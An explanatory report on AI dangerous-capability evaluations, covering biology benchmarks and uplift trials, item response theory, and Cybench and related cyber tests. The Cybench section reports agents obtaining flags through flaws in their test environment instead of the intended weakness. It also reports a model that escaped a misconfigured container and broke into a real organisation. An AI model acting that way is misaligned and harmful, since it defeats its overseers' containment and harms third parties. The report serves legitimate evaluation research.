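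The audit found large differences in how much developers published about biological testing. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although xAI began publishing WMDP scores two months later.

Even the most detailed reports were hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without a model. The company said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. The group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and the report did not say whether scores could go above 100%. Developers have good reason to withhold hazardous details, but stating the range of a scoring scale would not reveal any. *What do model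 reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* assesses reports more broadly, using a list of reporting criteria called STREAM. For any single test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partially met no more than 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23.

Ho and Berg also asked whether the tests would persuade people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. They found two objections that the tests did not fully address. One concerns somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing experiments. A model can answer every written question about a technique without showing that it could teach someone to perform it. The trials that developers had run with people were also mostly text-based.

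Ho and Berg reply that this objection may overstate the importance of physical skill. Expert virologists list it among several bottlenecks and don't seem to treat it as the main one. Tacit knowledge also includes intellectual skills, such as recognising the likely cause of a failed experiment. So high VCT scores should matter to anyone who sees tacit knowledge in this wider sense as a barrier.

The other objection is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Existing tests barely cover this obstacle. Ho and Berg answer that many people already have access to such laboratories, and that an attacker may not need one for every kind of biological weapon. That reply changes the threat model, because people who already work in laboratories are usually not novices. The useful measure would then be how much a model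 helps trained people, whereas most of the public argument is about novices.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did make the possibility hard to rule out. They thought trials in real laboratories would probably be needed to settle the objection about physical skill, though they expected these trials to be imperfect too. A trial could overestimate the danger by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or underestimate it by running for less time than a determined attacker would spend.

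### Which questions still separate models

A benchmark's average score doesn't show which questions a model gets right, which matters most when the test is close to saturation. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together.

In a common version of the theory, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model has an ability θ on the same scale as b. The probability that the model answers correctly is

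P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The parameter a sets how steeply that probability rises around this point. A question with a high a separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. If a is near zero, weak and strong models are about equally likely to answer correctly, which can be a sign that the question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong.

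Easy questions barely distinguish between strong models. Suppose two models with abilities of 2 and 3 are given an easy question with difficulty b = −2 and a = 1.5. The weaker model has a 99.8% chance of answering correctly and the stronger a 99.9% chance, so both will almost certainly get it right. On a harder question, with b = 2.5 and the same a, their chances are 32% and 68%, so a few such questions would begin to show the difference between them.

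Under the same theory, a question provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a model of ability θ. This is largest when P is one half. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) likewise states that a question is most informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty. For a model with θ = 2.5, the easy question in the example provides about 0.0026 units of information and the hard one about 0.56, so it would take more than 200 easy questions to match one hard question. A thousand-question benchmark can therefore be less useful for comparing leading models than a few dozen well-chosen problems.

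In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to biology tests to learn what benchmark data show about new AI capabilities. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of tasks still separates models. They also found that recent improvements are concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real-world risk.

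This finding shows that saturation does not necessarily mean progress has ended, because a small rise in an already high average may come entirely from the few hard questions that matter most. The RAND result does not measure risk, however. Item response theory estimates how hard a task is for models, not whether the task is relevant to making a weapon. Ellison and colleagues judged relevance separately, using an interpretive classification of the tasks.

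The estimates are also less reliable at the extremes. If every model answers a question correctly, the data show only that its difficulty is below the weakest model's ability, and the estimate of b drifts towards minus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that small samples of models make such problems more likely. That study used answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and predicted a model's performance from 1 to 3% of the questions. This would make testing cheaper, but a short test made from old questions will saturate just as the full one did.

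Test writers therefore keep looking for harder material. OpenAI now has models predict the results of biological experiments, mostly from unpublished laboratory data, so that they cannot have memorised the answers. On all four such tests in OpenAI's current set, GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold that the company associates with helping experts create new kinds of threat. The tests have no human expert scores on which to base the thresholds. For three of them, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the thresholds preliminary.

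Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model must estimate the probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis. With 21 results, a few lucky predictions could change the score considerably.

### Novices at a computer

None of these benchmarks measures how much AI helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI improved novices' answers to biology benchmarks (*in silico* means on a computer). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer problems in two separate groups, one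 with AI and one without.

The participants could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study. Participants had ample time, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

On VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Uplift was about 5.4 by the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but the internet-only score is so low that it may consist largely of lucky guesses. Expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%, which is lower than the score for novices with AI. Across the study's eight benchmarks, novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven. They also beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

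Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices' accuracy over all the tasks rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI. That is a large effect, roughly three and a half times. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

The comparison with experts deserves more caution. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was set up to give novices plenty of time. The results on written questions come from only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most novices at getting answers out of a model.

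Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, novices with AI scored 25.3%, and experts scored 32.5%. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that novices sometimes rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it. It also means that much of the uplift in this study came from people passing on some of the models' answers, so the trial results are not very independent of the benchmark scores.

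AI made no clear difference to novices' scores on one benchmark, a set of long virology problems. They scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Both groups had received the scientific paper on which the problems were based, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. If so, the result gives some support to O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model adds little for a person who already has the right document. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants.

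The study also looked at safeguards, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' refusals. The study's summary says that most participants reported little difficulty, but not mentioning difficulty is weaker evidence than reporting none.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that sceptics of written tests had asked for. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

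The five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the remaining task was measuring RNA. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

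People in the AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. At first these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available in August. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial provided little evidence about moderate effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

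Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual tasks suggest a small benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in success rates was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

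The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became apparent, so the result is more a reason for another trial than a finding in its own right.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. In the AI group, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

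### Why both trials can be right

| | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 on written questions, 47 on longer computer tasks | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Eight weeks of four-hour sessions |
| Models | Early and mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Evidence of success | Correct answers and working computer solutions | Physical samples that passed laboratory tests |
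| Success with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% on the core tasks |
| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% on the core tasks |

The models were of about the same generation, so differences in their ability do not explain the results. Chance alone is not a sufficient explanation either. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, as it did for the computer tasks, about 17 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Although the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling, its results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one for the computer tasks.

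The more likely explanation is that the two trials measured different things. A benchmark question is already a good prompt, because an expert has chosen the relevant facts, described the problem in the correct terms and made sure it has an answer. The novice can paste it into a model. In the laboratory, the novice first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it without knowing which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason benchmarks overestimate how much models help untrained people. Forty per cent of their AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often convey a problem better than a beginner's description.

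Mistakes also have more serious consequences in the laboratory than on a computer-based test, where a wrong answer loses one question. In the laboratory, a wrong answer can waste days of work and leave the novice unable to tell whether the advice or the execution was at fault. The clearest example is the DNA assembly task, where models often produced incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

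These details complicate the objection about physical skill that Ho and Berg discussed. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. DNA assembly, which requires a good deal of analysis on paper before any lab work, went much worse than planned. This was partly because models gave poor advice, which should become less of a problem as they get better at working with sequences. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might therefore give a different result.

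The laboratory trial does not address the objection about access to facilities, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. This made it easier than a real attempt, as did not having to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial was harder in other ways, because participants could work only during the sessions, had just eight weeks, and presumably cared less about the outcome than a determined attacker would.

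Neither trial covers a model that runs the experiment itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Turner, describes a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. There is not yet a threshold for a worrying result. With real equipment, such a system would depend much less on a novice's manual skill or ability to ask good questions, but the novice would still need access to an advanced, well-resourced facility like the one assumed in the simulation.

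## Cybench and the testing of hacking skill

Computer security is easier to test than biology, because testers can build a vulnerable system, let a model attack it and check whether the attack worked. Cybench does this with 40 tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which human teams race one another. When Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published the benchmark in 2024, the best model solved seven of the 40. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task the company ran, on every attempt.

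### How Cybench packages a task

In a CTF task, the flag is hidden behind a planted weakness. A solver who produces the flag has almost certainly found a way in, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack to mark the task.

Competitions publish their tasks in different formats, so Zhang and colleagues converted them all to one format. Each task has a description that states the goal and, if there is a server to attack, its address. Starter files can be local, where the agent can open and change them, or remote, on a separate server that the agent can reach only over a network. In one task, the agent can study a copy of the server's code that contains a dummy flag, but the real flag is only on the live server.

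The last part is the evaluator, a program that compares the agent's answer with the real flag and awards 1 or 0. It also awards 1 if the flag appears in the output of the agent's commands, even if the agent never submits it.

Cybench runs its tasks inside containers, which are sealed-off software environments. The agent works in one that runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and any servers it has to attack run in others. Zhang and colleagues first ran a task server in the same environment as the agent, which let the agent get into the server from the inside without using the planted weakness. In another case, an agent recovered the flag from data that the set-up process had left in a cache. The researchers found both problems by inspecting the runs by hand, then fixed them. OpenAI's o1-preview model similarly completed a broken CTF task through a flaw in the testing infrastructure.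 An automatic evaluator would count all three cases as successful hacks.

Isolation also protects outsiders. According to a letter to Meta from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that a misconfiguration had let its Muse Spark 1.1 model reach the internet during a CTF test, and that the model had broken into a real organisation.

### The agent's loop

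Zhang and colleagues describe the agent's work as a loop with three operations. At step t, the agent has a memory m and faces an environment s:

Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

The response r contains one action a, which is either a command or a final answer. A command may change the environment (by creating a file, for instance), and its output o goes into the memory along with the response.

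In the 2024 tests, the model's memory held only the initial prompt and the last three responses and outputs, so the model lost anything older unless it had copied it into a later response. Each response therefore had five fields: a reflection on the last output, an overall plan with progress so far, a thought about what to do next, a log of earlier commands, and the action.

The agents also worked under tight limits. An agent working without hints had one attempt of 15 turns. It could read 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and, for most models, write 2,000. A human expert limited to 15 commands and a memory of the last three would probably fail tasks they could otherwise solve, so the 2024 scores are better read as a lower bound on what those models could do.

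### Forty tasks from four competitions

| Competition | Organiser | Tasks in Cybench | Tasks made public | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse | Company | 17 | March 2024 | 4,493 |
| SekaiCTF | CTF organisation | 12 | October 2022 to August 2023 | 981 |
| GlacierCTF | CTF organisation | 9 | November 2023 | 831 |
| HKCert | Government | 2 | February 2023 | Over 500 |

All four competitions set professional-level tasks. Two earlier public collections used less advanced ones. InterCode-CTF used tasks for high school students, which its authors solved in 3.5 minutes on average. The NYU CTF Dataset used tasks from a university-level competition.

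Zhang and colleagues selected competitions by how many of their tasks still worked, how easy the tasks were to run, and how good the published solutions were. They then wrote a solution script for every task. The script runs the steps that can be automated and prints the flag, which an automatic check compares with the right answer. This shows that each task is solvable in the environment the agent gets, so a model's failure is unlikely to be due to a broken task.

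The tasks fall into six categories:

- Cryptography (16 tasks): recovering a secret from a flawed use of encryption.
- Web security (8): finding and using weaknesses in web applications.
- Reverse engineering (6): working out what a compiled program does without its source code.
- Forensics (4): extracting hidden or deleted information from files, memory or network traffic.
- Miscellaneous (4): tasks that fit none of the other headings.
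- Exploitation (2): using flaws in software to run code or gain higher privileges on a machine.

This mix reflects which tasks were available and spread well over the range of difficulty, not how attackers spend their time. Cryptography makes up 40% of the score, exploitation 5%, and web applications, which Anthropic describes as the largest attack surface for cybercrime at scale, 20%. A model that did very well on the cryptography tasks and failed all the others would have outscored every model tested in 2024.

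The researchers also wanted recent tasks, to limit contamination. They cite the NYU dataset paper, which reported that a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended.

### First solve time as a scale of difficulty

Cybench grades a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Organisers reward the first team to solve a task with extra points or prizes, so good teams have a reason to work quickly. Zhang and colleagues prefer this measure to the points that organisers assign in advance, which are only estimates of how hard a task will be.

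First solve time is a flawed human baseline because it records the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, often made up of several practised people, and is little guide to how long a typical expert would need. When Anthropic grades its own CTF tasks, it estimates how long one person would take, though it calls these estimates very rough.

The fastest solve time also depends on how many teams compete. Suppose each team has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a task within ten minutes. Among 500 teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Among 4,493 teams, it is about 99%. The same task could therefore look much easier in the HackTheBox competition than in HKCert's.

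The first-solve times are also less exact than they look. HackTheBox did not publish first solves, so the researchers used the earliest time among the eight teams that completed every task. This excludes any team that solved one task quickly but got stuck on another. In all four competitions, the clock starts when the event opens or the organisers release the task, not when a team begins work, so a task that the best teams left until the next morning will look harder than it was.

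The two HKCert times are estimates. For one task, the organisers announced the first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event. They had released a second batch of tasks at the 4-hour mark. Because the task was labelled "easy", the researchers assumed it belonged to that batch and put its time at 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the correct time is nearly five hours.

Such errors matter most when a result depends on a single task. The leaderboard on the Cybench website lists each model's success rate and the hardest task it has solved, as measured by first solve time. The hardest task GPT-4o solved with hints in the main 2024 experiment was the HKCert task, whose first solve time was assumed to be 52 minutes.

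First solve time works better for ranking tasks than for comparing models with people. In the 2024 tests, agents had some success on 73% of the tasks that took the first human team 11 minutes or less, and none on longer tasks unless they had hints.

### Three scores for one task

A weak model will score zero on most hard tasks, and a zero does not distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that never got started. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each task into subtasks, which are questions with short answers that lead step by step towards the flag. They ran every task both with and without these questions. In the version with questions, the agent receives them one at a time, with five turns and one submission for each, and the final question always asks for the flag. This produces three scores:

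- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag without any subtasks, and 0 otherwise.
- Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the agent gets the final subtask right, and 0 otherwise.
- Subtask performance is the fraction of subtasks the agent gets right.

The paper gives an example in which GPT-4o worked through a task with five subtasks. It missed the second and got the other four right, including the flag. Its subtask performance was 4/5, or 0.8, and its subtask-guided performance was 1, because that score counts only the flag. The unguided score comes from a separate run, so it cannot be worked out from this example.

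GPT-4o could recover from its mistake partly because the wording of the third question revealed the answer to the second. Subtasks make the test more sensitive, but they also guide the agent through steps that a real attacker would have to work out alone. The unguided score is the relevant one for estimating what a model could do without expert help.

### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, with one attempt per task.

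| Model | Unguided (%) | Subtask-guided (%) | Subtasks (%) | Longest first solve time, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 | 11 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 | 11 minutes |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 | 11 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 9 minutes |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 9 minutes |
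| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 9 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9 minutes |

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by two tasks without hints, and its apparent decline with hints was one task. The subtask scores separate the models better and rank them differently. OpenAI's o1-preview got the most subtasks right but completed only four tasks on its own, which suggests that it could often identify a system's weakness but not complete the attack.

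GPT-4o's subtask score was low because it submitted an answer to only 49% of the subtasks, compared with 78% for o1-preview. When the two models did submit an answer, they were right about equally often, 58% of the time for GPT-4o and 60% for o1-preview.

The researchers also tried giving harder tasks more weight, using the base-2 logarithm of first solve time in minutes. A two-minute task has a weight of 1, and the hardest task has a weight of about 10.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score fell from 17.5% to 8.4% because it had solved only tasks near the easy end. The weighting had little effect on how the models compared with each other.

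### Four scaffolds, two models

Zhang and colleagues then tested the two strongest models with four scaffolds. The standard one, called structured bash, has the five response fields described above. The action-only scaffold keeps only the command or answer. The pseudoterminal scaffold keeps one terminal session open, so the agent can send keystrokes and interrupt a program while it runs. The last scaffold adds web search to structured bash. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the best of three attempts.

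| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Action-only | 15.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Web search | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

The pseudoterminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. With the pseudoterminal and the subtask hints, Claude solved a task that took the first human team to solve it 2 hours and 3 minutes. GPT-4o often left out the character that corresponds to pressing Enter, so its commands didn't run. In one attempt it needed eight more turns to correct this, more than half the turns it was allowed, and then made the same mistake again.

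Having to write out its reasoning also helped GPT-4o. In a task that split the flag into pieces, GPT-4o with the standard scaffold recognised one piece as a fragment and searched for the rest. In all three action-only runs, it submitted a single piece as the answer.

Most of these gaps are only one to three tasks, so the exact percentages mean little. But GPT-4o's trouble with the Enter key was clearly a failure to operate the test software, unrelated to security, so a developer who tried only the pseudoterminal would have underestimated the model. Neither model got past the 11-minute mark without hints on any of the four scaffolds.

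### From 17.5% to 100%

Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant for years, and its hardest task had taken human teams 136 times as long as any task the models solved on their own. The benchmark still looked difficult in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini leads Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*, an independent comparison of nine agents, with a score of 25% in a single run that cost $5.88. Scores took about a year to rise the rest of the way.

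| Model | Source of the score | Tasks and attempts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 40 tasks, 1 attempt | 17.5 |
| o3-mini | Princeton | 40 tasks, 1 run | 25 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, April 2026 | Not stated | 43 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI, April 2026 | Not stated | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 37 tasks, 30 attempts each | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 37 tasks, 30 attempts each | 79 |
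| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 37 tasks, 30 attempts each | 93 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | 35 tasks, 10 attempts each | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | Meta, July 2026 | Single-attempt rate | 65.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta, July 2026 | Single-attempt rate | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Meta, July 2026 | Single-attempt rate | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Meta, July 2026 | Single-attempt rate | 100.0 |

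xAI's scores come from its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and Meta's come from its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Anthropic and Meta report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. A task that a model solves in 3 of 30 attempts adds 0.1 to the total, but it would add 1 if the tester counted only the best attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 made 30 attempts at each task it faced and solved every task at least once.

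Anthropic left out three tasks in February and five in April, citing infrastructure problems both times and also a lack of time in February. If Mythos Preview had failed all five tasks missing in April, its score on the full benchmark would be 87.5%. There is no particular reason to think it would have failed them, but they were not left out at random.

Marking errors mattered more. In April, Anthropic announced that its system had marked some successful submissions as wrong. In the corrected results, Opus 4.5 rose from 79% to 89% and Opus 4.6 from 93% to 100%, although the smaller set of tasks may account for part of the change. The earlier scores probably understated both models' ability, and Opus 4.6 may already have solved every task it ran when Anthropic described its performance as close to perfect.

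Small gaps between rows of the table mean little for the same reason. Meta reports 95% for Opus 4.8, which is lower than Anthropic's corrected score for the older Opus 4.6, more plausibly because the set-ups differ than because the newer model is less skilled. Meta, for example, removes refusals and occasional errors before it calculates scores. The rise in scores since 2024 reflects better set-ups as well as better models. Anthropic gives its models a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and a range of professional security tools, far more than the 2024 agents had.

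Contamination is harder to assess because the competitions' solutions were public before Cybench existed, and every model from 2025 or 2026 could have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. Yet memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the rise in Cybench scores. Meta also ran a separate, curated set of CTF tasks, on which the score rose by 17.9 points, from 72.0% for Muse Spark 1.0 to 89.9% for version 1.1, compared with 27.5 points on Cybench. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has saturated nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests, including ones developed with outside partners.

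Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February 2026, and in April said it was "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. The company was also considering whether to stop reporting CTF results. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights results on four other cyber tests. Meta still reported Cybench in July, along with harder tests on which the same models' scores differ widely.

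Saturation also weakens comparisons between leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Cybench cannot settle that dispute, because two models that both score 100% could still differ greatly on tasks harder than any in the benchmark.

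xAI used Grok 4.20's lower Cybench score to argue that the model did not exceed the current frontier and therefore did not substantially increase risk. Cybench was the company's only practical test of the model's hacking skill. The argument has some force, since an attacker who can already use a better model gains little from a worse one. But it assumes that the better model is equally willing to help, and an attacker might reasonably prefer a weaker model that refuses less. In the same system card, Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, a test that asks agents to carry out crimes such as fraud and hacking.

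The card also shows that knowledge and practical skill can differ widely. Grok 4.20 answered 91% of the WMDP cyber questions correctly and solved 53% of the Cybench tasks.

### The case for CTF tasks as a proxy

Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF tasks are effective proxies for real hacking. Teachers and employers have long used CTFs to develop and measure security skills, and organisers write new ones every year, so the tasks keep up with current technology. Some are toy puzzles, but others closely simulate professional work, and Cybench includes tasks built around publicly documented vulnerabilities in real software. The agent has to read unfamiliar code, form a hypothesis about what is wrong, write an attack and correct it when it fails, none of which WMDP tests.

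The Cybench paper also argues for making the whole benchmark public, while recognising that attackers could use the agent too. It reasons that similar tools were already available, that defenders also stood to gain, and that governments lacked systematic evidence about what models could do. The Cybench website adds that testing had not revealed significant risks. That was fair for agents that, without hints, could not solve any task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but it would need revising for the models of 2026.

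Meta's accident supports the idea that CTF skills transfer to real attacks. A model that was supposed to be solving a CTF task compromised a real organisation when its container failed. This shows that CTF skill is more than skill at puzzles, though one incident doesn't show how often such an attack would work or how well the victim had protected itself.

Still, a Cybench task omits much of what makes a real attack difficult, above all an opponent. Nobody watches the server during a run, blocks the agent's connection or repairs the weakness halfway through. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators go beyond CTFs and passive targets to environments with active defenders. Anthropic mentions a human competition of this kind, the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect vulnerable networks from live attackers.

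Cybench's tasks have no defender, so stealth doesn't affect the score. An agent that gets into a server by flooding it with thousands of requests scores the same as one that gets in with a single request, although a competent security team would probably notice the flood.

The tasks are also small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF task usually demonstrates one skill in isolation, whereas real operations can chain several weaknesses together. An intruder in a company's network may have to move through many machines, work out what each one does and keep access for weeks. The longest Cybench task took about a day to solve, and most of that time was presumably spent finding one difficult idea.

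Cybench also gives the agent its target, with the address and often the source code in the task description. A real attacker has to decide whom to attack, learn what systems they run and judge whether the likely gain is worth the effort.

Perhaps the most important help an agent gets in Cybench is that every task is known to have a solution. Someone planted the weakness, checked that a person could find it and made sure that success would produce an unmistakable string of text. An agent that has failed ten times has therefore missed something. In ordinary software, there may be nothing to find, and a researcher has to decide when to give up. Even the Cybench tasks based on real vulnerabilities use flaws that someone had already discovered. Anthropic now puts much of its testing effort into whether models can find weaknesses that nobody planted, which is a different skill.

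These omissions all make Cybench easier than a real attack, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than this suggests, because many real attacks are technically simple. Anthropic lists outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords among the weaknesses common in real systems, and exploiting them requires less ingenuity than solving a professional CTF task. A model that fails most of Cybench could still help a criminal try simple methods on thousands of poorly protected targets. By February 2026, before any model had a published score of 100%, Anthropic had disrupted criminals who were using AI models to attempt extortion.

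## Cyber tests beyond Cybench and what they show about attacks

A perfect score on Cybench shows that a model can solve self-contained puzzles that someone designed to be solvable. Newer tests come closer to real attacks. Some use flaws that programmers accidentally left in real software, while others require a long series of steps across a simulated company network. The most open-ended tests give the model a real system and a goal, and nobody knows in advance whether an attack is possible. A high score on such tests is more worrying, but the tests are harder to grade and contain.

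### Flaws in real software

CyberGym is a public benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities in real programs that have since been patched. The model reads a description of the flaw and writes code meant to crash the unpatched program. An automatic check runs the code on both versions, and the model gets credit only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not, since a crash in both would mean that the code had triggered a different flaw.

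In its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, about 78% of that maximum, and Mythos Preview essentially reached it. Epoch AI suspects the true maximum is lower still, because the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that when any flaw counts, leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time.

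A crash alone rarely gives an attacker much. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test whether a model can use a described flaw to take control of a program, ideally by making it run code of the attacker's choice. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves the standard protections on. It scores how many of 16 capabilities the model gains, so a partly successful attack still earns some credit. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. It turns the standard protections off and gives credit only if the attacker's code runs.

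ExploitGym's developers estimate that 60 to 70% of its flaws allow such an attack. If the figure is 65%, about 584 of the 898 tasks are possible, so a model that solves 300 has a raw score of 33% but has solved about half of the possible tasks. The raw score alone therefore overstates how much a model can still improve on the benchmark.

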